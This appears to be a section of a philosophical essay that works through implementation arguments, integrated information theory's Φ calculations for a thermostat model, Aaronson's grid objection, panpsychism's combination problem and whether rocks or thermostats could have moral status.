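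Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answers that Putnam has matched only what happened on one occasion. To implement a machine, an object must also be one that would go from state A to state B however it got into A. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state with no label. The machine may also have rules for states that never came up in those seven minutes, and nothing about the rock corresponds to them.

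Chalmers then shows that a defender of Putnam can meet this demand fairly easily. Suppose an object contains a clock (a part that reliably steps through a sequence) and a dial (a part that stays where someone sets it). The object will reliably run through a different sequence from each dial position, and with suitable labels these sequences cover every rule of any machine without input. Chalmers concludes that machines without input are too trivial to describe a mind, because each of their states has only one possible successor.

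A thermostat whose heater is off will turn it on if the room gets cold and leave it off otherwise, whereas a rock with a clock and a dial would pass through the same labelled states whatever the temperature. However, an object that records all its inputs can have a distinct state for every possible input history, and we can label those states as we like. By this standard, a device that always prints zero, together with a record of its inputs and a dial, would count as implementing a machine that tests numbers for primality and then also prints zero.

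Chalmers closes the loophole by requiring the machine's state to consist of several components, each in its own region of the object and each changing in the right way depending on the others. An object could imitate this with records only if every component stored the states of all the components at every step. With three components, the records would triple in size at each step. After 100 steps they would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long. The object would soon be larger than the known universe, so real rocks do not implement the organisation of a brain.

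This answer protects theories that require complex organisation for experience better than theories that require little. Chalmers accepts that every object implements a machine with one state and that most implement one with two. If experience requires almost no organisation, it is almost everywhere. In *The Conscious Mind*, he explores the view that wherever there is causation there is information, and perhaps experience too. On this view, a rock realises information by expanding and contracting. He would still hesitate to call the rock itself conscious, because it lacks the obvious set of states that defines a thermostat as an information processor. The rock contains many systems, but their experiences would not belong to it, just as his own do not belong to his office.

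Shagrir also argues in *Computation Implementation Cognition* that one object can implement several complex machines at once and so might have several minds. Chalmers accepts that possibility and compares it to a computer running two programs, but Shagrir thinks such cases undermine the idea that implementing the right computation is enough for a mind.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Mark Bishop argues that what would have happened cannot matter to experience. He defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open physical system implements the sequence of states that a machine goes through on a particular run. Suppose the window is wide open, the heater runs all night, and at midnight somebody glues the thermostat's contact shut. The device behaves no differently before morning, but it would no longer switch off if the room got warm. By Chalmers's definition,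 it has stopped implementing the thermostat's machine. If implementing that machine gave the thermostat any experience, the glue would have ended it without changing anything that happened that night. Someone who finds this incredible can say that the actual sequence is enough, but then there is as much reason to attribute the same experience to the rock. Bishop takes that consequence as a reason to deny that running a program is ever enough for experience.

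## What integrated information theory calculates for a thermostat

Integrated information theory (IIT) implies what Bishop found incredible. Giulio Tononi proposed the theory in 2004 and has revised it with colleagues several times since. It ties experience to a system's causal structure, which includes what the system would have done in other circumstances. Gluing a thermostat's contact shut changes that structure, even on a night when the contact would have stayed shut anyway. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023) gives a comparable case with five simple units that excite or inhibit one another. With one of the units on, the network's Φ (phi), the theory's measure of the amount of experience, is 22.26. With that unit off but still able to come on, Φ is somewhat lower. Fixing the unit off, so that it cannot come on, lowers Φ to 3.35.

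### From waking up to Φ

In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), Tononi compared a person with a photodiode, a light-sensitive device. The person says "light" when a screen turns on, and the photodiode beeps. Both tell light from dark, but presumably only the person sees anything. Tononi proposed that this is because the person's state rules out a vast number of alternatives, while the photodiode's rules out only one.

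Later versions of the theory start from features that every experience supposedly has. In the preprint of version 4.0, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) imagine waking up to a white wall, a bed and one's own body. The experience exists for the person having it. It is specific, since the wall is white rather than another colour. It is a single whole, because the left side of the scene does not appear separately from the right. It is definite, since it includes the scene in front of the person but not the wall behind. It has structure, with the body on the bed and the bed in the room.

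Proponents of integrated information theory then infer that whatever physically underlies an experience must have matching features, which they define in terms of cause and effect. Its units must affect one another and favour a specific state, and must do both as a whole. They must also form a definite set, with parts that have causal roles of their own. The proponents describe this step as an inference to a good explanation, so a critic can accept their whole description of seeing a white wall and still reject the physical requirements.

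Version 4.0 uses two numbers. Small phi, written φs, measures how far a system's influence on itself depends on its being one whole, and it settles whether and where there is an experience. Big phi, Φ, adds up the integrated information in the causal roles of the system's parts and in the overlaps between those roles. It is supposed to give the amount of experience. To find φs, we compare the system with a copy whose connections have been cut:

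φ(cut) = p × log₂(p / p_cut).

Here p is the probability that the present state leads to the next state it most strongly favours, and p_cut is that probability after coin tosses replace the signals across the cut. A similar calculation runs backwards to the system's past. φs is the smaller of the two results at the system's weakest cut, the one with the smallest loss relative to the number of connections it could sever.

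### A pair and a chain

Suppose units A and B are both on, and at each step they copy each other's last state, each with a 0.75 chance of copying correctly. The chance that both are on at the next step is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. If we cut both connections, each unit is equally likely to be on or off, and the chance drops to 0.25. The loss is 0.5625 × log₂(0.5625/0.25) ≈ 0.658. Cutting only one connection loses half as much, so the loss per connection is the same for both cuts. The theory settles such ties in favour of the larger loss, so φs is 0.658.

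If we remove the connection from B to A, the system becomes a one-way chain. Nothing in the system then affects A, so we treat its next state as a coin toss. The chance that both units are on next is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The weakest cut runs from B to A, where there is no connection, so the chance stays at 0.375 and the score is 0.375 × log₂(1) = 0. Every purely one-way system scores zero for this reason, however large or clever it is.

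The formula has since changed. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, argue that a system with only one possible next state has no alternatives from its own point of view, and so makes no difference to itself. They therefore cap φs at −log₂ p, which is zero when the next state is certain. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, derives the result for any ring of n units that copy one another with reliability η:

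φs = the smaller of 2ηⁿ log₂(2η) and −n log₂ η.

The first expression alone gives the 2023 value. For the pair:

| Reliability of each copy | φs by the 2023 formula | φs with the 2025 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (pure chance) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 1.37 | 0.30 |
| 1 (never fails) | 2 | 0 |

A ring can have a fairly high φs but very little Φ. In the 2023 paper, a ring of six units that copy one another almost perfectly has a φs of 1.74 but a Φ of only 7.65, because its units have causal roles individually but not in combination. Six units in a densely connected lattice have a Φ of 11,452.

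### The photodiode that is barely conscious

Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) present version 3.0 of the theory in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. They describe a photodiode that they call minimally conscious, and calculate its Φ as 1. It has a detector, D, and a predictor, P. D receives two light signals and one signal from P, and comes on if at least two of the three are on. P copies D, so once D has come on, it takes less light to keep it on.

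We can check that value by hand. When exactly one light signal is on, D comes on only if P was on, so each element copies the other. Each element's current state therefore determines the other's previous and next states, which would otherwise be equally likely to be on or off. In version 3.0, a shift from even odds to certainty scores 0.5, once for the past and once for the future. Each element's role has an integration of 0.5, the smaller of these two scores. Cutting either connection destroys both roles, since a role needs a cause and an effect. The total loss is 2 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, which matches the published value.

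Without the signal from P to D, the photodiode still detects light but has no experience, because it is a one-way chain. The feedback can also have no effect when the wiring is intact. Regardless of P's state, D turns on when both light signals are on and stays off when neither is. By the theory's reasoning, Φ should be zero in either of these light conditions.

Oizumi and colleagues describe the photodiode's experience as roughly "it is like this rather than not like this". The experience does not involve light, because D's state carries information only about P, and P's only about D. They add that a temperature detector with the same wiring would have exactly the same experience. This is the closest they come to discussing a thermostat, and it implies that a conscious thermostat would feel neither warm nor cold.

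If the photodiode's elements never fail, the 2025 cap reduces its φs to zero. The photodiode, the theory's standard example of a minimally conscious device, would then have no experience.

### Strip, heater and room

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) say in *Integrated information theory* that nobody has computed these quantities for any real physical system. The reasoning below therefore applies the formulas to a crude model of a thermostat with on-off parts, and is not a published result.

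A simple thermostat is a one-way chain from strip to switch, so φs is zero. If a magnet creates the gap between the switching temperatures, the contact's previous state determines its next one while the room is between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. Mayner and colleagues treat a single unit of this kind as a system. Outside that range, the temperature alone determines the contact's state, and φs is zero again.

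The largest candidate is the whole heating loop of contact, heater and room. This is a ring of three, so Tanabe's formula applies. If every link works nine times in ten, the results are:

| System | φs by the 2023 formula | φs with the 2025 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Strip and switch, one-way | 0 | 0 |
| Contact with magnet, room at 20 °C | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Contact with magnet, room at 17 °C | 0 | 0 |
| Contact, heater and room | 1.24 | 0.46 |

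On this model, the thermostat would have the least experience when its goal is thwarted. Leaving a window wide open all night would remove whatever trace of experience the device had, rather than make it suffer, because the contact stops depending on its own past once the room is too cold.

Working reliably does not give a thermostat a high φs either, once the cap is applied. If the magnet holds the contact correctly 999 times in 1,000, the 2023 formula gives a φs of almost 1, but with the cap it is about 0.0014. Mayner and colleagues find that a single unit's φs is highest, at 0.427, when it keeps its state about 74 per cent of the time, which would be too unreliable for a thermostat.

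These systems overlap, and the theory's exclusion rule allows a system to have experience only if its φs exceeds that of every other system sharing any of its units. By the table's figures, the loop has the highest φs, so the thermostat, heater and room air together would have an experience, while the thermostat and heater would have none of their own. The same rule produces odd results for people. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* points out that if the members of a workshop talked so intensely that the group's phi exceeded each person's, the group would become conscious and its members would stop being conscious.

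Exclusion also means that a change outside a thermostat could end its experience, for example if an electrician connected it to a better integrated system without altering the device. Barrett and colleagues report the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch's objection that this conflicts with the theory's claim that experience exists for itself. They reply that experience exists for itself in the sense that it does not depend on an outside observer's point of view, and that outside matter can still influence it.

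Whether the loop has a higher φs than the contact alone depends on the length of a time step, which is part of what the theory calls grain. Over half an hour, the heater largely determines whether the room is warm. Over one second, it adds about 0.0014 °C and has almost no effect on whether the room is warm. If the heater's link to the room is barely better than chance, say 0.51, the loop's φs falls to about 0.01, which is lower than the contact's. The theory uses whichever grain gives the highest φs, so the half-hour loop would still have a higher φs than the contact, provided that it qualifies.

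The room may not qualify as a unit in the thermostat's feedback loop. Each unit must be more integrated than any system that could be built from its parts, and a roomful of drifting air molecules is a poor candidate. If the room fails this test, the loop does not count as a single system, and experience, if there is any, belongs to much smaller things in the metal and the air. Small differences can change the result. In one example from Mayner and colleagues, two noisy logic gates count as a single larger unit if a noise setting is above 0.096 and as two separate units if it is below.

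Barrett and colleagues raise a more basic problem. The formulas use the probability of the next state given only the present one, but at many grains that probability is not fixed, because it also depends on the system's history. Suppose we describe a heating system only by whether the heater is on. With the window shut, the heater runs for 20 minutes at a time, so whether it will still be on in a minute depends on how long it has already been running. The theory requires a comparison across all grains, including this one, but provides no agreed way of handling it. The formulas also require a list of separate states, whereas temperature varies continuously. Strictly, then, version 4.0 gives no value for a real thermostat or, as Barrett and colleagues also note, for a brain.

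### Aaronson's grids

The best-known objection to the theory is that some devices simpler than a brain would have a higher Φ. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection in 2014 in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. An expander is a network in which each unit has few connections, but dividing the network into large pieces requires cutting many connections. If the units are XOR gates, which turn on when an odd number of their inputs are on, Φ grows without limit as the network grows. A large enough network of these gates would therefore have a higher Φ than a human brain, although it only repeats a trivial calculation.

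Tononi accepted the conclusion in a 14-page reply. Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi also said the gates need not form an expander, because an ordinary flat grid would be conscious too. Aaronson puts the Φ of a square grid of n gates at about √n, so a million gates would have a Φ of about 1,000. These figures come from a version of the theory that was already out of date, but Tononi set that aside because the principle was the same.

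Aaronson considers the grid a reductio of the theory. He later wrote, in *Integrated Information Theory*, that "the brain might be an expander, but not every expander is a brain". As with the small networks, nobody can check that a grid feels nothing. In *What is IIT?*, the philosopher Adam Pautz (2018) credits the theory with simplicity and elegance but counts high integration in simple systems among its problems.

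Tononi can also defend the claim about the grid by pointing to the back of the human cortex, which contains grids of neurons. The theory uses these to explain why the visual field feels spread out in space. If that explanation is right, a grid of gates might experience empty space. But the evidence for the explanation comes from grids inside living brains, which already have whatever else experience requires.

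Barrett and colleagues try to make the result less alarming. A grid of inactive gates stays as it is, so its experience would never change. It would contain only empty space, with no sense of time passing. They conclude that such a grid would be only minimally conscious despite its huge Φ. To say this, they have to give up the theory's claim that Φ measures the amount of experience. They also admit that a grid with any experience at all may still seem a problem.

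Under the 2025 cap, a grid of gates that never fail has a φs of zero, so Aaronson's conclusion about perfect gates no longer follows. But the cap rises with the number of gates, because small chances of error add up. For a million gates that each fail once in a million steps, it is about 1.44, so a large and slightly faulty grid could still have experience according to the theory.

### The charge of pseudoscience

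In September 2023, 124 scholars signed an open letter that said integrated information theory should be labelled pseudoscience. Anil Seth, the biological naturalist, called the label inflammatory. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues argued in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (*Nature Neuroscience*, March 2025) that the theory is unscientific because its core claims are "untestable even in principle". Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examined the charge in the same journal and looked for constructive lessons in the dispute.

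The 2023 paper describes three devices, each with three units, that count coins and open a gate after the eighth. They behave identically and step through the same cycle of eight overall states, but the first has a Φ of 21.01, the second has a Φ of 3.64, and the third splits into three tiny systems. No observation of their behaviour could therefore confirm that one has more experience than another. Doerig and colleagues made a similar argument against recurrent processing theory. Tononi and his colleagues accept that systems can behave alike and differ in experience, and they call a one-way copy of a conscious system a zombie.

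Other claims of the theory can be tested in people. For instance, it predicts that silent neurons contribute to experience if they are able to fire, but not if they are disabled. It also inspired a clinical measure, the perturbational complexity index. Researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. The response is reliably simpler in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakeful rest, and doctors have used the index to assess patients with brain injuries. But Barrett and colleagues stress that the index is a stand-in for Φ, not an approximation to it, and that the results also fit other theories, including global workspace theory. Experiments designed to decide between those two theories also test their predictions about human brains.

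The word "unscientific" is therefore too sweeping for the whole theory, but the critics have a strong case about thermostats. Even if every prediction about people came true, we would still have to extend the theory from billions of neurons to a single contact and a magnet, and formulas that agree about people could disagree about the contact. The 2023 and 2025 formulas already differ by a factor of about 700 for a contact that fails once in a thousand steps.

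### Scattered experience without feeling good or bad

Critics often object that the theory implies panpsychism. Barrett and colleagues accept the label but think the theory implies an unusual kind. On their reading, systems with experience fill space and time without gaps, and nearly all of them are tiny and experience almost nothing. Tononi calls these tiny systems "ontological dust".

IIT is not panpsychism in the strict sense, because it does not assume that fundamental physical things have experience and it sets conditions that they can fail. A particle that belongs to the main system in a person's brain has no experience of its own, because exclusion rules it out. Under the 2025 cap, an isolated unit whose behaviour is completely predictable or completely random has none either. A large object does not have experience just because it contains things that do. A rock is probably a collection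 of tiny systems with no experience as a whole, and the same is probably true of a thermostat. Some panpsychists use Φ to decide which collections have experience as a whole, but they also hold that fundamental physical things have experience, a claim IIT does not make.

Even a high Φ would leave open whether anything is pleasant or unpleasant for the system. Albantakis and colleagues do not count mood or emotion among the essential features of experience, because people can conceive of experiences without them and can have such experiences through meditation or drugs. Φ is a sum over causal roles, with no sign to distinguish pleasure from pain. According to the theory, the quality of an experience lies in how those roles are arranged, so researchers might one day use it to identify a painful arrangement. Barrett and colleagues doubt that the theory could capture the capacity for suffering.

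For a narrow sentientist, then, Φ alone gives no moral status to the photodiode or to an enormous grid that experiences empty space. A broad sentientist who accepts the theory has to grant some moral status to both, and perhaps to a great deal of dust. Barrett and colleagues suggest reserving the word "consciousness" for richer cases and calling the rest "proto-consciousness", partly to ease worries about giving rights to too many things. But if dust has any experience at all, renaming that experience gives a broad sentientist no reason to deny the dust moral status.

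## Which things would have experience if panpsychism were true

Integrated information theory sets a condition for experience and leaves open whether an electron meets it. Panpsychists think experience is already present in basic matter, many of them because they believe physicists leave something out.

### What an electron is in itself

When physicists say that an electron has mass, they mean that it resists acceleration and attracts other things with mass. When they say that it has negative charge, they mean that it repels other electrons and attracts positive charges. The philosopher Philip Goff, in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, concludes that physics leaves us completely in the dark about what the electron is, apart from what it tends to do. Bertrand Russell made much the same observation in 1927, and the argument that grew out of it runs roughly as follows:

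1. Physicists describe what matter does, not what it is in itself.
2. Matter must be something in itself.
3. No description of what matter does implies that anything feels.
4. People feel, and they consist of ordinary matter.
5. So what matter is in itself must account for their feeling.
6. The only thing we know in itself is experience.
7. So the simplest hypothesis is that all matter involves experience, down to the fundamental particles.

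The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* gives a regress argument for step 2. To know what flammability is, we have to know what burning is. If burning were only a tendency to cause something else, and that were only a tendency to cause a third thing, and so on, we would never find out what any of them was. Russell commented that things cannot all be "each other's washing".

Two thought experiments support step 3. In the first, we imagine a zombie like those in Chalmers's trolley case, whose brain works exactly as ours does but who feels nothing. If we can imagine this without contradiction, the workings of a brain do not by themselves imply pain. In the second, a scientist named Mary has learned every physical fact about colour vision in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like, which she could not work out from the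 physical facts.

Galen Strawson, who defends panpsychism, contrasts experience with liquidity. No single water molecule is liquid, but the way the molecules slide past one another explains why water pours. Nobody can explain in this way how neurons that feel nothing add up to a pain.

Step 5 does not establish that electrons feel anything. In 1979 Thomas Nagel reached a similar point and concluded only that basic matter has some further properties which, in the right arrangement, imply mental states. Those properties might not be experiences themselves. Philosophers called panprotopsychists think they are not, and on their view a rock may contain no experience.

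Goff gets from step 5 to panpsychism by appealing to simplicity. We know what the matter of our own brains is like in itself, because we have its experiences, and the simplest guess is that other matter is the same kind of thing. He compares this with physicists' choice of Einstein's special relativity over Lorentz's earlier theory, which made the same predictions and fitted common sense better but was less simple. But the only matter we know in this way belongs to conscious brains, so our sample could not have included matter without experience.

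### Where the rivals disagree

Dispositional essentialists reject step 2. They hold that there is nothing more to an electron than what it does, so they need an answer to the regress.

Physicalists often attack step 3. Some say that Mary gains only an ability, such as recognising red when she sees it. Others say she comes to think of a fact she already knew under a new concept, as someone might know all about H₂O before learning that it is water. If our concepts of pain and of brain processes are different enough, we could imagine one without the other even if they were the same thing.

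Emergentists accept that feeling does not follow from what matter does. They say a basic law of nature makes it appear when matter reaches a certain arrangement, although none of the parts felt anything before. Strawson thinks emergence with no reason behind it would be unintelligible "even to God". But every theory takes some laws as basic, and some panpsychists need a law like this themselves to get from the experiences of particles to those of people. Goff, Seager and Allen-Hermanson (2022), in *Notes to Panpsychism*, ask why these panpsychists don't have the law link non-conscious matter directly to human experience.

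Illusionists deny that pain has a special inner quality, so they reject step 4 in the sense the argument needs. Panpsychists think we are more certain of that quality than of anything in physics. Illusionists can reply that the account of the brain has to explain this certainty too.

Experiments are unlikely to settle whether panpsychism is true. Luke Roelofs (2021), in *Is Panpsychism at Odds with Science?*, argues that panpsychism and materialism predict the same public observations. Roelofs, a panpsychist, says the one exception is our own consciousness, which each of us can check and which panpsychism leads us to expect but materialism does not. This supports panpsychism only if the theory that electrons have experience gives us reason to expect that people do.

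### A hundred feelings

In 1890, William James described the difficulty that philosophers now call the combination problem. He wrote that if we pack a hundred feelings as close together as we can, each remains the feeling it always was. If a feeling that belonged to the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and nobody could deduce it from the other hundred.

Sam Coleman argues that minds cannot combine. Suppose one mind feels only a toothache and another tastes only coffee. A mind made of both would have to feel a toothache and nothing else, and also taste coffee and nothing else, which is a contradiction. A panpsychist can reply that the "nothing else" is not part of either experience and stops being true when the minds combine.

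Goff has used the argument of step 3 against panpsychism, which he defends. We can imagine a creature that is physically just like a human being and whose particles each have experience, but which has no experience as a whole. If imagining a body without pain shows that physical facts are not enough for pain, then imagining this creature shows that particles' experiences are not enough for a person's experience.

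Goff proposes that some relation between the particles in a brain bonds their experiences into one. We cannot see how it does so because physicists do not describe the intrinsic nature of relations, or of things. Mørch (2018), in *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?*, also considers fusion, in which the particles' experiences merge into the person's and stop existing separately. Fusion avoids making the person's pain redundant. If the particles' experiences already accounted for everything the particles do, including pulling a hand off a hot stove, a separate pain would have no further effect.

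According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, panpsychists generally agree that nobody yet has a fully adequate solution to the combination problem. The entry compares their situation to that of Darwin, who proposed natural selection decades before modern genetics existed. The comparison supports being patient with panpsychism, but Darwin had a great deal of other evidence for his theory.

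### Socks and rocks

The combination problem makes it hard for panpsychists to explain how a person's consciousness arises from that of smaller parts, but it also lets them deny that a rock is conscious even if its parts are. Although "panpsychism" literally means that everything has a mind, most of its present defenders claim less than that. Goff says that most of them would deny that your socks are conscious, while asserting that socks ultimately consist of things that are.

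Hedda Hassel Mørch separates three ways in which a thing can be conscious. A person is conscious as a whole, a table or a heap may be conscious only in the sense that it has conscious parts, and a particle in a brain may be conscious only as part of something larger. Most panpsychists would class a rock as an aggregate, like the table and the heap. Its electrons may each have some extremely simple experience, but if a hundred feelings do not make a further feeling just by being close together, neither do trillions of trillions in a lump of granite. The twentieth-century panpsychist Alfred North Whitehead thought that in lifeless matter the activities of the basic units interfere with each other and average out, while a living body coordinates them.

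Even if all fundamental things have experience, it does not follow that rocks do, because a whole does not share every property of its parts. Any collection of things with mass has mass, but a collection of small things can be large. Panpsychists who deny that rocks have experience have to say that experience is not like mass in this respect, and then explain what happens in a brain that does not happen in a rock.

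### Which wholes are subjects

*If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?* (Roelofs and Kuske 2024) surveys the proposals. Universalists, including Roelofs, think that every object and every collection of objects has some experience. Biopsychists restrict experience to living organisms and whatever is fundamental. Freya Mathews, an environmental philosopher, defends a version in which the cosmos as a whole is also a self. Mørch uses the exclusion rule of integrated information theory to say when experiences combine, so the subjects are the maxima of Φ, the systems with more integrated information than any system that overlaps them. A panpsychist could also borrow a functional condition, such as a global workspace or open-ended learning, and use it to explain when simple experiences combine rather than when experience first appears.

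The table shows whether each thing would have experience as a whole. An entry marked "inferred" applies a view's rule to a case that neither the view's defenders nor Roelofs and Kuske settle.

| Which wholes have experience | Electron | Rock | Thermostat | Plant | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them (Roelofs) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Living things and the cosmos (Mathews) | No, only as part of the cosmos (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Yes | Yes |
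| Maxima of Φ (Mørch) | Yes, unless it is part of a larger subject | Probably not (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) | No, but its cells may | Yes |
| Those that meet a functional condition | Yes | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Yes on most conditions (inferred) |

These views differ more on plants than on thermostats. A single plant cell is probably more integrated than the whole plant, so Mørch wrote in Philosophy Now's *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* that a plant would be "a society, not an individual". Roelofs and Kuske add that when a gardener grafts a branch onto another tree, the leaves at the branch's tip carry on as before, which makes it odd to think of either tree as a single self.

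### Can anyone draw the line?

In The Brains Blog's *4. Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, Roelofs argues that if panpsychism is true, even a table leg has experience. A series of objects could run from a brain to a table leg, each arranged almost exactly like the next. Drawing the line between subjects and mere aggregates at any one step looks arbitrary, as it does in Chalmers's descent from dogs to thermostats. A vague boundary does not help, because panpsychists think that experience, unlike baldness, does not reduce to anything else. By the same reasoning, the air in a room and the solar system have experience too.

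The example of freezing water does not help opponents of panpsychism, although it did help against Chalmers. Freezing is only a change in how molecules are arranged, and panpsychists deny that experience is only an arrangement.

Mørch has a better answer, which is that a sharp line need not be arbitrary. One vote can decide an election, and the rule that the candidate with the most votes wins is still sensible. Likewise, moving one atom could raise a system's Φ above that of its parts, and a rule that picks the highest Φ could still be sensible. However, researchers keep changing how they calculate Φ, as they did between the 2023 and 2025 formulas.

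Mørch also found a conflict between integrated information theory and the argument for panpsychism. According to the theory, a brain with silicon neurons would have the same experience as an ordinary one if its neurons worked in the same way, and atoms inside a conscious brain have no experiences of their own. But according to the panpsychist argument, what a thing does depends on what it is in itself, which is experience. Silicon and carbon atoms behave differently, so their experiences should differ. Mørch concludes that the two views are incompatible as they stand, and suggests small changes to integrated information theory that might reconcile them.

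Universalism avoids the conflict but implies that some strange things are subjects of experience. Mørch's examples are the combination of a toe and a piece of a shoe, and a pair of people having a fight. If one of them thinks "she is wrong" and the other thinks "I am not wrong", the pair would have both thoughts at once. Roelofs can reply that the pair does not believe anything. On Roelofs's account, a whole automatically shares the bare experiences of its parts, but an experience works as a thought in the whole only if it is connected to what goes on in the rest of the whole. Roelofs also denies that the pair adds any experience to the world. A woman and her brain may both be conscious without there being twice as much consciousness, and counting the solar system as conscious is likewise just another way of dividing up the experience that already exists.

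These replies make universalism less bizarre, but they also make "the rock is conscious" mean very little. Roelofs accepts this. When people ask whether fish are conscious, they are asking about a richer kind of consciousness, so the panpsychist's easy "yes" does not answer their question.

### Whether feedback holds a thermostat together

The parts of a rock respond to each other, as a thermostat's do, so this doesn't make a thermostat more of a single thing than a rock. If we tap one side of a ten-centimetre lump of granite, the other side moves about 20 millionths of a second later, whereas a heater may take minutes to warm the strip in a thermostat through the air. If tight causal contact were enough to make something a subject of experience, the rock would be a better candidate than the thermostat.

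Unlike a rock, a thermostat has a feedback loop. On Roelofs's account, this makes no difference to bare experience, since both objects have whatever experience their parts have. For the richer kind, Roelofs asks how far a part's experience responds to, controls and coordinates with events elsewhere in the whole. The experience of the thermostat's metal strip, if it had any, would do this slightly more than that of a grain in the rock, and far less than a dog's pain.

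The loop also has different boundaries from the thermostat, as it did in the model of the heating loop under integrated information theory. It includes the heater and the air but not the thermostat's casing and screws, so if the loop were the subject, most of the thermostat would not be part of it.

Mathews does not think that feedback makes something a subject. She says that a heat-seeking missile does not "reach out" for heat sources, because it has no ends of its own and is not a self. Itay Shani, who thinks that the cosmos is fundamentally conscious, says that a subject must build and maintain an inner domain. A thermostat presumably fails this test too, because it helps keep a room warm but did not build the room and is inside it.

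The French philosopher Raymond Ruyer distinguished organisms from machines by how their parts interact. In a machine or a crowd, he thought, the parts affect each other superficially and step by step, so the whole has no point of view even if every part does. Roelofs doubts that this is a fundamental difference, and nerve signals do pass from cell to cell, so Ruyer's test may exclude dogs along with thermostats. If it does not, he needs another reason to treat a chain of neurons differently from a wire.

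### Value in every particle

In *The moral parody argument against panpsychism* (2022), Zach Blaesi sets out an argument that would put value in a rock's electrons, parallel to the one that puts experience there. Suppose a man kicks a dog for fun. We could know every natural fact about his boot, his motives and the dog's nerves, and still sensibly ask whether the kick was wrong. Blaesi imagines Moral Mary, who knows all such facts but lacks whatever gives the rest of us moral concepts. She seems to be missing something, so wrongness does not seem to follow from the natural facts.

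We could add a basic law that attaches wrongness to those facts, but panpsychists object to such laws in the case of experience because they are complicated and unexplained. That leaves the view that the fundamental particles already have moral or similar properties, out of which right and wrong arise. Blaesi calls this panmoralism and treats it as a reductio of the reasoning for panpsychism. If that reasoning also leads to panmoralism, something is wrong with it, though panpsychism itself might still be true.

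One reply is to accept the conclusion, since if electrons have experience and experience matters, then perhaps all matter has value. Blaesi answers that only some kinds of experience may matter, and that even if an electron's experience had value, the electron itself might not. Einar Duenger Bohn has defended a view related to panmoralism. On his approach, if badness is a basic property of a seizure, the neuron firings that make it up are bad too, but only together. Blaesi objects that this doesn't explain why the firings would be bad only in that arrangement.

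Panpsychists can also say that the parody starts from a weaker premise. Someone with toothache can hardly doubt that they are in pain, but many philosophers deny that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks or wants. If there are no such facts, the particles do not have to supply them. This reply will not satisfy panpsychists who are as sure that kicking a dog for fun is wrong as they are of their own toothache.

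Those panpsychists might say instead that the dog's pain explains why the kick is wrong. Moral Mary would then fail to understand how bad pain is, and neither the dog nor its electrons would need an extra moral ingredient. This reply works only if the badness of pain follows from how pain feels. If someone could know exactly how pain feels and still sensibly ask whether it is bad, Blaesi's argument would apply again, this time to the badness of pain.

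## Whether panpsychism would give rocks and thermostats a moral claim

Someone can reject Blaesi's panmoralism and still conclude that every particle has moral status. Many panpsychists think that experience is what makes a thing matter morally, and these two views together seem to imply that rocks matter:

1. Anything that has experience has moral status.
2. All matter has experience.
3. So all matter has moral status, including rocks and thermostats.
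4. That is absurd.
5. So step 1 or step 2 is false.

The thermostat's goal plays no part in this argument.

### Where to stop the argument

A critic of panpsychism can reject step 2. A panpsychist can reject step 1, which is broad sentientism. Someone convinced of both can deny step 4 and accept that rocks matter morally. The argument shows only that steps 1, 2 and 4 cannot all be true, so people will give up whichever they are least sure of.

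Morozov (2025), in *The Normative Problem for Panpsychism*, thinks there are good reasons for both steps 1 and 2, so panpsychists cannot easily avoid the conclusion. To support step 1, he borrows a case from the philosopher François Kammerer. A man wakes every night in agony, unable to move, then falls asleep after two hours and forgets it. His suffering never shows in anything he says or does, but it would be wrong to give anyone this condition. Morozov adds a slime that can feel pain but cannot think, and says it would be wrong to torment it. Both cases involve pain, so they support narrow sentientism just as well. A narrow sentientist can accept that rocks have experience and still deny that they matter, if nothing in a rock feels good or bad.

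Keith Frankish, an illusionist, thinks panpsychism itself undermines step 1. Roelofs and Kuske quote his remark that "a property so ubiquitous cannot in itself have any ethical significance". But a property can be ubiquitous and still matter. If the universe contained only people in pain, their pain would still be bad. Roelofs and Kuske also suspect that few panpsychists will want to deny the link between consciousness and ethics, because panpsychists argue for their view by treating consciousness as a deep and important feature of the world.

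A critic who wants to use step 4 against step 2 could draw on *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status* (Gough 2024), where Gough argues that moral status partly determines which things are conscious. His main evidence is the scientific debate about pain in fish. The two sides largely agree about how the fish behave and what happens inside them, but disagree about how closely a fish must resemble a human to count as feeling pain. Researchers ask, for example, whether an injured fish will accept a drawback to reach a painkiller. Taking a painkiller doesn't prevent damage, so Gough thinks researchers choose this test because it shows whether the state is bad for the fish. On his view, whatever is conscious has moral status, so anyone who knew that rocks had none could infer that they are not conscious.

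It is hard to know that rocks have no moral status without first deciding whether they feel anything. Most people who are sure that kicking a rock does not wrong it are sure because they think it feels nothing, so a panpsychist will not accept their certainty as independent evidence.

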